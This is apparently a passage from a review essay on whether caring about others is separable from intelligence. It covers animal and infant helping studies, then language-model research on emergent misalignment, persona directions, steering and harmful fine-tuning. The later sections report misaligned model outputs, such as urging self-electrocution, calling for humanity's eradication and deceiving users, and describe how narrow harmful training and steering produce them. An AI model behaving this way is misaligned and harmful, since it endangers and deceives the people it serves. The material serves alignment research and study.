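If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of test. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special social skills, which help children learn everything else from their culture. They acknowledge that children may instead be good at understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts, since the children also did better on some physical tests that required them to infer a hidden cause.

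Copying accounts for much of the social gap, and only three trials measured it. Without the copying tests, the children average about 69% on the social tests and the chimpanzees 49%, which roughly halves the difference. The testers were also the same species as the children but not the apes, though Herrmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made no significant difference. The tests may also be poor at detecting differences between nonhuman species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons scored much as apes do, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens.

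None of these tests measured helping, but they show that social cognition can differ greatly between species with similar physical skills.

*The Structure of Individual Differences*, a 2010 follow-up, examined which test scores correlated in the same numbers of chimpanzees and children as the earlier study. Both species' scores showed a factor for spatial skill. The chimpanzees' scores showed only one other factor, while the children's showed two, one for physical problems and one for social problems. So skill with objects and skill with people are at least partly distinct in two-year-olds.

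The result for apes may not hold. In 2026, *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* reported on 48 apes of four species that took six tests repeatedly over a year and a half. Scores on the non-social tests correlated with each other. Scores on the social tests did not correlate with those scores or with each other, even though individual apes performed quite consistently over time. Apes may have several unrelated social abilities, or the tests may not measure what their designers intended. In either case, a single score is a poor measure of an ape's social intelligence.

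Herrmann and colleagues report that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tests but better on social ones, which is a double dissociation between species. The dogs' advantage may have come from domestication, perhaps as a by-product of selection for tameness. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing the animals that were least fearful and aggressive towards people, without selecting for cleverness. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues reported that cubs from this tame line used human gestures to find hidden food about as well as puppies did, and better than cubs from an unselected line.

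A change in temperament had apparently improved a social skill. The unselected foxes might have had the same skill but been too wary of people to use it, in which case the test partly measured fear. The experiment also tested only how foxes respond to people, and a fox that is friendly to its keeper may still ignore another fox in trouble.

### Which primates feed each other unprompted

Researchers distinguish unprompted helping from helping in response to a sign of need. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested unprompted helping in 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of Swiss kindergarten children.

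Burkart and colleagues put food on a board outside the cage (or, for the children, out of reach). An animal could bring the board closer by pulling a handle, but it couldn't reach the food from there, and the board slid away if it let go. So a group got food only when one member held the handle while another ate. The researchers analyzed the last two of several sessions, by which time the animals had had plenty of chances to learn that pulling got them no food. They also ran sessions without food, and counted an animal's pulling as help only if it pulled significantly more often when there was food. In the last regular session, the lion tamarins provided food in 98.6% of trials. The lion-tailed macaques provided none in either of the last two sessions.

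The researchers compared several possible explanations for these differences. One was cognitive ability, estimated from brain size. Another was shared infant care, meaning how much animals other than the mother look after the young. The table shows how much worse each of the other explanations fitted the results than shared infant care did.

| Explanation | Gap in fit, without humans | Gap in fit, with humans |
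|---|---|---|
| Shared infant care | 0 | 0 |
| Bonds between mates | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance around food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Hunting in groups | 23.6 | 29.4 |

The measure is the corrected Akaike information criterion, which combines a model's fit to the data with a penalty for complexity. A gap of Δ between two models corresponds to odds of about e<sup>Δ/2</sup> to 1 in favour of the better model. The smallest gap, 16, corresponds to about 3,000 to 1.

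Larger-brained species helped slightly less when Burkart and colleagues considered brain size alone, and brain size made no clear difference once they accounted for infant care. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence makes a species helpful. However, the researchers deliberately made the task easy enough for small-brained monkeys. Intelligence might matter more when it is hard to see how to help, since cleverer children in the games were more prosocial only when the task was complicated.

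The odds of 3,000 to 1 also make the case for infant care look stronger than it is. The sample includes only fourteen non-human species, and three of those that share infant care most (the marmosets and two kinds of tamarin) belong to one family. Burkart and colleagues corrected for relatedness but could not add independent cases. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists cotton-top tamarins and meerkats, which both share the care of their young, among animals that did not show prosocial tendencies in earlier experiments.

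Its list of unhelpful animals includes chimpanzees, but they have helped in other experiments. According to *Individual Goffin´s cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana) show flexible targeted helping*, chimpanzees in one study could choose between a tool their partner needed and several useless objects, and they passed the tool more often than chance. They did this more often when they could see into the partner's compartment. Chimpanzees may be able to recognise a need and sometimes respond to it, but seldom look for ways to help.

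The children's results fell close to the line that Burkart and colleagues had drawn from the other primates. The researchers suggest that our ancestors became unusually helpful when they began to share childcare, perhaps because the young could not find enough food for themselves on the savannah. In their account, this new motive to help then combined with an ape's intelligence, which led to teaching and language. If this is right, the motive and much of the intelligence had separate origins, but each later changed the other. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, which defends a similar account, acknowledges that such feedback makes it very difficult to tell which change came first.

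### Parrots, crows and rats

An animal that is preoccupied with food may fail a test of helping even if it is willing to help. One solution is to use tokens, which are worthless until an animal exchanges them for food. Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern trained African grey parrots and blue-headed macaws to hand a metal ring to a person in return for a piece of walnut. They then put two birds in adjoining compartments and gave ten rings to one of them, but only the other could reach the person.

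The Conversation's *African grey parrots help each other in times of need* describes how grey parrots passed rings to their neighbours. They passed fewer when the next compartment was empty or the neighbour could not exchange rings for food, so they were not just playing. Macaws passed very few, and tended to put the rings as near as possible to a person's hand whether or not another bird was there.

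The birds swapped roles after each trial, and the greys gave more to partners that had given them more, so some of their help may have been an exchange of favours. That would still be prosocial behaviour, but a selfish bird could also do it if it remembered how much its partner had given.

The Conversation suggests that grey parrots became good at tracking favours because they live in flocks of up to 1,200, whereas blue-headed macaws live in groups of about ten. Because the comparison covers only two species, any other difference between them could explain the result equally well. The flock-size explanation also fits poorly with *Reading wild minds*, a comparison of seven primate species in which skill at reading an opponent's mind increased with brain volume but not with group size.

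Crows and ravens are also very clever, but researchers have generally found them unhelpful in such tests. However, the results depend a good deal on the type of test. Azure-winged magpies gave food to one another in one experiment, but *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* found that they did not help when they had to pass tokens. Tests can also make animals look more helpful than they are. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* describes capuchin monkeys that passed tokens into the next compartment even when it was empty.

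Rats, which have much smaller brains than apes, also help each other. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) reviews experiments in which rats learned to open a door to release a trapped companion, and mice chewed through a paper lid to do the same. In a sharing test, rats chose an option that fed both themselves and a partner more often than one that fed only themselves, but not when the partner was a toy.

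Rats will also give up a little to avoid hurting another rat. Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues let rats choose between two levers that both delivered food, one of which also gave a neighbour an electric shock. Many rats shifted towards the harmless lever. But they were less reluctant to cause a shock when the harmful lever delivered three pellets and the harmless lever delivered only one.

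So helping does not require much intelligence. The rats' motives are less clear. A rat that frees a companion may want to stop its distressing cries, or may simply want company. Similarly, a person who turns off a neighbour's smoke alarm to get some sleep has helped the neighbour, but not out of concern. Charron and colleagues favour tests without pain or fear, partly because instinctive survival responses can confuse the results.

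### Infants who watch helpers

Many animals help without being very clever, so human children might also begin caring about others before they can reason well. A 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues seemed to show this in the first year of life. Infants watched a character try to climb a hill. Another character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When offered these last two characters, 26 of 28 infants reached for the helper.

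*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers (2025)* reports a much larger replication of the experiment. Researchers in 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and used the results from 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Of these infants, 49% chose the helper. In a control condition where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 56% chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. If the infants were split about evenly between the conditions, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. A slight preference for helpers remains possible, but not one close to the size found in the original experiment.

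In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) found better results with a different scene. Eleven-month-olds watched videos in which one puppet returned a dropped ball and another took it away, and then looked more at the puppet that returned it. They also cite a meta-analysis in which the preference for helpful characters remains despite the failed replications. But the infants in their study did not reliably prefer the more helpful puppet if it had behaved differently just once.

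These infants were older than most of those in the replication, and the researchers measured looking instead of reaching, so the two results are compatible. The hill experiment is no longer good evidence that babies favour helpers, though they may start to around their first birthday. A preference for helpers would also be weak evidence of moral motivation, since Ray too prefers helpful people, who are more useful to him.

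### When children start to help

Evidence of helping itself is stronger. Moll and Tomasello describe experiments by Felix Warneken and Tomasello in which 18-month-olds saw an adult run into difficulty. The children helped in various ways, such as opening a cabinet when the adult's hands were full of books. Three young chimpanzees raised by people also helped, but only by fetching things the adult was trying to reach. Even 12-month-olds pointed to an object an adult was looking for.

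Children also treated a joint activity as something both partners should continue. When an adult stopped in the middle of a game, every child tried at least once to get him to start again, for example by pulling him back by the arm. The three chimpanzees never did this, even when they needed the adult's help to get food, though three animals are too few to support conclusions about all chimpanzees.

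The children helped when they were still poor at solving some simple problems. In the study by Herrmann and colleagues, children a year older mostly failed to use a stick to get a reward, which most chimpanzees managed. Children can therefore be helpful before they are generally good at working out how to reach a goal. Helping does require some social cognition, because a child who opens a cabinet for an adult has to understand what the adult is trying to do.

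*Individual differences in toddlers' social understanding and prosocial behavior* found only a weak link between the two, which suggests that understanding others is not the main thing that makes children help. Parents' ratings of their toddlers' social understanding correlated at 0.18 with their ratings of prosocial behaviour, and some of that may reflect parents who rate their children generously on everything. In direct observation, toddlers who helped someone in distress had higher ratings for social understanding than those who did not, but there was no such difference for sharing or for helping with a practical task. Noticing what an upset person needs is probably harder than noticing that someone has dropped a peg, which may explain why the results differed.

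*Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood* summarises a meta-analysis of 76 studies, which found that children aged 2 to 12 who were better at working out what others think were more likely to act prosocially. The link was stronger from the age of six. Only seven of the studies included children under three, so there is little evidence about when helping begins.

The link may also reverse with age. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, a stranger asked children and adolescents to do an extra task, and told the children they could refuse. Better mind-readers helped more among children but less among adolescents. One study cannot establish that this happens generally, but we might expect it if social cognition first lets children see how to help, and later also lets them see when they can refuse without anyone minding.

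## Changing a language model's values while measuring its abilities

Researchers can alter how a language model treats people and measure its abilities before and after. This comes close to changing how much the model cares about others while leaving everything else about it the same, which nobody can do with a crow or a toddler. Researchers can also give a second copy of the model the same amount of harmless training, to check whether training of any kind would have had the same effect. Studies of brain injury have no such control, and in comparisons of finished models, size, training text and safety training all vary together.

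If a language model's good conduct and its abilities depend on the same mechanisms, making it behave badly should also make it worse at maths, reasoning and following instructions; otherwise, it should keep those abilities.

An early hint came from a video-game agent that Lauro Langosco and colleagues described in 2022. The agent had learned to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation. It shows that an agent can stay skilled while pursuing the wrong target, but neither target had anything to do with morality, and the researchers had changed the game rather than the agent.

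### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates in the original study as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48.

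Betley and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on the same flawed code, presented as material for a computer security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Both copies had practised writing nearly identical code, so the difference in behaviour came from what the code suggested about its writer. Writing flawed code for a security class takes the same skill as writing it to harm users, but it doesn't suggest that the writer is malicious.

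This contrast may not hold for smaller models. Nadaf gave both kinds of training to Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model. The copies trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. A finer measure, of how the first step of training shifted the model's probabilities, supported the original finding, but the difference was small.

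Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, so it is not limited to code. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so harmful training must do more than undo safety training. When they rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, it sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona", whereas the original model had often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

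### What a direction inside a model is

To find out why training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior more broadly, researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. At each layer, Qwen2.5-14B represents each piece of text as a list of 5,120 numbers, or a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers. The simplest way to find one is to average the activations for one kind of text, such as reckless advice, and subtract the average for another, such as cautious advice.

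Suppose that h is the model's list of numbers and v is a direction, scaled to have length 1. The model's position along v is the product h·v, which comes from multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Researchers can push the model along the direction, which they call steering, or remove the direction altogether:

steered: h + αv

removed: h − (h·v)v

α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way. For a two-dimensional example, let h be (2, 1) and v be (0.6, 0.8). Then h·v is 1.2 + 0.8, or 2, so removing the direction means subtracting 2v from h, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along v, and its component at right angles to v is unchanged. The operation is therefore quite selective, but it removes everything the model represents along v, which may be more than the researchers intended.

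Wang and colleagues trained a second network to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million directions, only a few of which are active at any moment. They found the 1,000 directions whose activity rose most after harmful training, steered the model along each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o along this direction made it misaligned, and steering misaligned copies the opposite way made them behave better.

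Steering towards the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it get more facts wrong. Steering in a different direction, associated with sarcasm and satire, could produce factual errors. So bad conduct and inaccuracy were partly separable within one model. However, Wang and colleagues compare the style of the misbehaviour to that of a comically evil character, and a pension fraudster who talked that way would struggle to convince customers.

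Retraining the model on fewer than 150 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and retraining it on the same number of examples of correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. So few examples could hardly have taught a model to behave well from scratch, so it had probably kept what it needed to do so. The copy retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, which suggests that the tendency to write insecure code is at least partly distinct from the broader misalignment.

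### Removing and adding the shared pattern

Wang and colleagues found their directions by comparing a model before and after harmful training, while Nadaf looked for the pattern in a model that had not yet had harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once with a note describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a note describing the same speaker as careful. Because only the note changed, any difference in the activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects, including code, and found that the differences lay largely along the same few directions.

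He then removed this shared pattern from the activations throughout harmful training. In a separate test, he added it to the original model without any harmful training.

| What Nadaf did | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful training only | 27.7% |
| Harmful training with the shared pattern removed | 0.0% |
| Harmful training with a random pattern removed | 27.5% |
| No harmful training, shared pattern added at increasing strength | 0.0% to 45.4% |

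At least 98% of the steered model's answers remained coherent over this range, and adding a random pattern of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the pattern helps cause broad misalignment, at least in this model. When Nadaf removed the pattern from an already misaligned model, the misalignment fell by only about a third, so the pattern is not the only cause.

The drop to zero is weaker evidence about separability than it seems. The copy trained without the pattern also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour Nadaf was trying to teach it. He did not test its general ability, so it may have lost the capacity to represent a bad character of any kind. Another of his experiments makes such a loss plausible. He stopped harmful training from changing a related set of the model's weights, or parameters. Misalignment fell slightly, but the model's score for portraying a bad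 author on request fell from 9.3 to 3.5. Blocking changes to a random set of weights left that score unchanged. A model that cannot portray a swindler may also be worse at recognising one, and moral understanding includes recognising wrongdoing.

Adding the pattern is better evidence, because nearly half the model's answers became misaligned while its weights, and everything it had learned, stayed the same. But coherence is a low standard for ability, since an answer can be coherent without being intelligent.

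### Steering moral choices and checking test scores

Some studies from 2026 measured abilities more thoroughly. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked eight small models to make choices on behalf of an invented person. In one case, Alex has been credited €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. They found a direction in the models' activations by comparing cases where the person had a history of good deeds with cases where the history was morally neutral. They then steered the models both ways along this direction in cases with a neutral history.

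Steering at a moderate strength raised the probability of the most moral option by up to 17 percentage points and lowered it by up to 16. The effect varied widely, and for one model, Qwen2.5 7B, the probability changed by less than three points in either direction. La Cava and Tagarelli also gave the models shortened versions of six standard tests in subjects such as science, arithmetic and common sense.

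| Steering | Average change in test scores |
|---|---|
| Moral direction, moderate strength | −0.92% |
| Random directions, moderate strength | −0.95% |
| Moral direction, strongest setting chosen for each model | −2.31% |

Pushing the models along the moral direction reduced their abilities no more than pushing them along random directions did, so the small loss probably comes from disturbing the network at all. If ability depended on whatever the moral direction represents, pushing along it should have reduced ability more. These results are averages, and one model's abilities suffered more than the others'.

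Adding the steering direction made these models choose more morally, and subtracting it made them choose less morally. This looks more like a change of preference than a loss of ability. A brain injury may make someone less considerate only because considerate behaviour is more demanding than other abilities, but such damage would not make anyone more considerate.

However, the choices were very simple. A model only had to pick one of three labelled options in a short story, and it gained nothing by keeping Alex's €30. The experiment shows that researchers can shift a model's moral choices with little effort, but it doesn't show that they changed the model's intrinsic goals.

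In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) steered three older models between utilitarian and deontological reasoning about everyday dilemmas. One of them, LLaMA-2, normally favoured utilitarian reasoning about 62% of the time. This rose to 84% when the researchers suppressed deontological reasoning and fell to 20% when they suppressed utilitarian reasoning. Scores for arithmetic, general knowledge and translation did not fall much at most settings. In the other two models, they dropped noticeably only when the steering was almost entirely towards deontology.

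This is weaker evidence about morality than it first appears, because the main measure was which theory a model named at the start of its justification. Both theories are also moral theories, so a person who switches from citing consequences to citing duties has changed how he argues but may be just as kind as before.

### How moral concepts are laid out

If researchers can steer a model's moral choices, the model must represent something related to morality. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 models represent moral concerns. They used a psychological theory that sorts these concerns into five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used short scenarios to find a direction for each foundation, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had already labelled.

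Each of the five directions distinguished posts about its own foundation from posts about ordinary social norms, even in the seven base models, which had been trained only to predict text. The separation was modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so many posts would be hard to classify this way. Later training changed these directions but did not create them. For example, it sharpened the direction for care in one Llama model and blurred all five in one Qwen model.

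Models therefore seem to gain this basic moral understanding by learning to predict human writing, which is also how they learn grammar and chemistry. This understanding would not make them care about cruelty, just as knowing what honest advisers say does not make Ray honest.

Steering along these directions changed how strongly the models endorsed each foundation on a questionnaire. Yu and colleagues report that the models kept their general ability at moderate steering strengths. But the steering also shifted answers about politics and other values, roughly matching how these correlate with the foundations in people. For instance, people who care a lot about loyalty, authority and sanctity tend to be more conservative. Steering along a direction found from moral scenarios therefore affects more than morality, even if it doesn't affect skill at arithmetic.

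### The damage that harmful training can do

Training alters a model more than steering does, because it changes the model's weights, and it can damage the model's abilities. A model that gives a terrible answer after harmful training may have become malicious, or it may have become worse at answering. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to distinguish these two cases. They gave each of eight models 13 kinds of harmful training and tested them for eight types of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with dangerous acts. They left out questions on the subject of the training, and measured ability and coherence separately.

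Some behaviours were already common before the harmful training, which left less room for them to increase. The benchmark therefore reports each rise as a share of the room available:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceived people in 60% of cases before training and 76% afterwards, Δ would be 0.16/0.40, or 0.4. The table gives each model's average Δ and the changes in its ability and share of coherent answers. Ability is the average score on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions.

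| Model | Rise in bad behaviour (Δ) | Change in ability, percentage points | Change in coherent answers, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
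| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The loss of coherence is the best evidence here against a clean separation between values and abilities. In six of the eight models, harmful training reduced the share of coherent answers by more than ten percentage points. An incoherent model is worse at nearly every task, including harmful ones such as fraud. The model that became most misaligned also lost the most ability, and Domingues and colleagues accept that part of its high misalignment score may reflect this loss.

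Across the eight models, the rise in bad behaviour has a correlation of about 0.66 with lost ability and 0.73 with lost coherence. Both figures depend heavily on one or two models. Without Ministral, the correlation with lost ability falls to 0.24. Without the two models at the bottom of the table, which the training hardly changed in any respect, the correlation with lost coherence falls to 0.39. Some models may be easier to alter than others, so that the same training changes both their behaviour and their coherence more, without either change causing the other.

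Harmful training made some models behave worse without reducing their abilities. Gemma-3-12B behaved considerably worse, while its ability scores rose slightly. Gemma-4-31B is a clearer case because its coherence barely suffered. Its bad behaviour rose only a little on average, but it became much more deceptive (Δ = 0.425) and no less able. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset and used other AI models to grade the answers, so any single figure could be inaccurate.

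Test scores may also exaggerate a loss of ability. A model that has learned to give bad advice might get a sum wrong because it is playing someone who gives wrong answers, just as Ray could fail an arithmetic test on purpose.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found a loss that ordinary tests don't detect. They trained four large models on flawed code, then tested their knowledge of 57 subjects with MMLU. None showed a detectable drop in accuracy, although GPT-4.1's score for good conduct had fallen from 93 to 42 out of 100. The test had only 228 questions, so a drop of two or three points could have gone undetected.

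Costa and Vicente also had the models answer a questionnaire about morals while playing 100 different characters. The characters became cruder after harmful training, with GPT-4o choosing one of the two most extreme ratings in 73% of its answers, up from 19%. Each character also answered less consistently when asked the same question again. Harmless training on secure code caused some of this too, raising the share of extreme ratings to 48%, but harmful training did more damage in every model. GPT-4o still made no errors when told to look up a number in a table, so it had not just stopped following instructions.

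This matters because playing a character draws on social cognition. To sell to a proud customer and a frightened one, Ray has to keep in mind how differently they think. If harmful training makes a model represent other people as more alike, the model loses part of the ability that manipulation requires. But the questionnaire did not test whether the characters' answers were accurate, so it is not yet clear whether these models would be worse at predicting real people.

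### Whether misaligned models can tell

A model that behaves badly might have lost its moral understanding, or might have kept it but stopped acting on it. One way to find out is to ask the model about itself. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions. At each stage they asked the models questions such as whether they were good or evil, honest or dishonest, and harmless or harmful.

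The models rated themselves on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst. Their average rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after harmful training and fell to 0.19 after retraining. Across the 15 versions, these ratings correlated at 0.79 with how harmful the models' answers were. The misaligned models apparently still understood morality well enough to call conduct like their own "harmful". In this respect, they resemble Ray more than they resemble someone who cannot tell right from wrong.

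The models' ratings of themselves could have other explanations. A model playing a villain will call itself evil because villains in stories do. A model trained to answer trivia questions wrongly might call itself harmful as another wrong answer. The trivia models rated themselves as worse than the code models did, which fits this second explanation, but they also behaved worse, so the difference in ratings could reflect the difference in behavior. The second explanation also doesn't easily account for the rise in the code models' ratings.

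The self-ratings were also too generous after retraining. The trivia models' score for harmful answers fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Models, like people, can recognize harm and still misjudge their own conduct.

### Why one vice brings others

People often confine their vices to one part of their lives. A man who cheats pensioners, for example, may still want his children's respect. In some language models, though, bad behavior apparently spreads from one area to others. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank. This is a problem for the view that a model's values are separate parts that developers can set one at a time.

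Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from human writing, including bad ones. Harmful training rewards the model for bad answers on one subject, and the easiest way to produce them is to strengthen a character who would give them, but that character also has views on other subjects. Nadaf gives a similar explanation for his results. In human writing, people who are reckless about one thing are often reckless about others, so a model that has learned this will treat recklessness about money as evidence about the writer in general.

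On this account, a model's moral traits are linked to each other and to its knowledge of people. Aristotle thought that anyone who has one virtue in the strict sense has them all, and these models seem to show a similar tendency with vices. This is consistent with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Some possible combinations may still be much easier to produce than others. For example, a model that sabotages code but is otherwise kind may be harder to train than one that is bad throughout.

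But moral traits can be linked to each other without being linked to ability. Human writing includes both brilliant and stupid villains, so a model could take on a bad character without becoming less capable. The agent that ran past the coin had no characters to draw on, and a system that learned only from games might not show this kind of spreading from one moral trait to others.

The tests in these studies also measure only part of instrumental capacity. They are mostly short questions about facts, arithmetic and common sense, and someone can do well on them without being able to carry out a plan over months. Psychopaths, for example, do well on intelligence tests but manage their own lives badly. A more demanding experiment would be to give the original model and its misaligned copy the same long project, such as running a simulated business for a year, and compare their profits as well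 as their treatment of customers.
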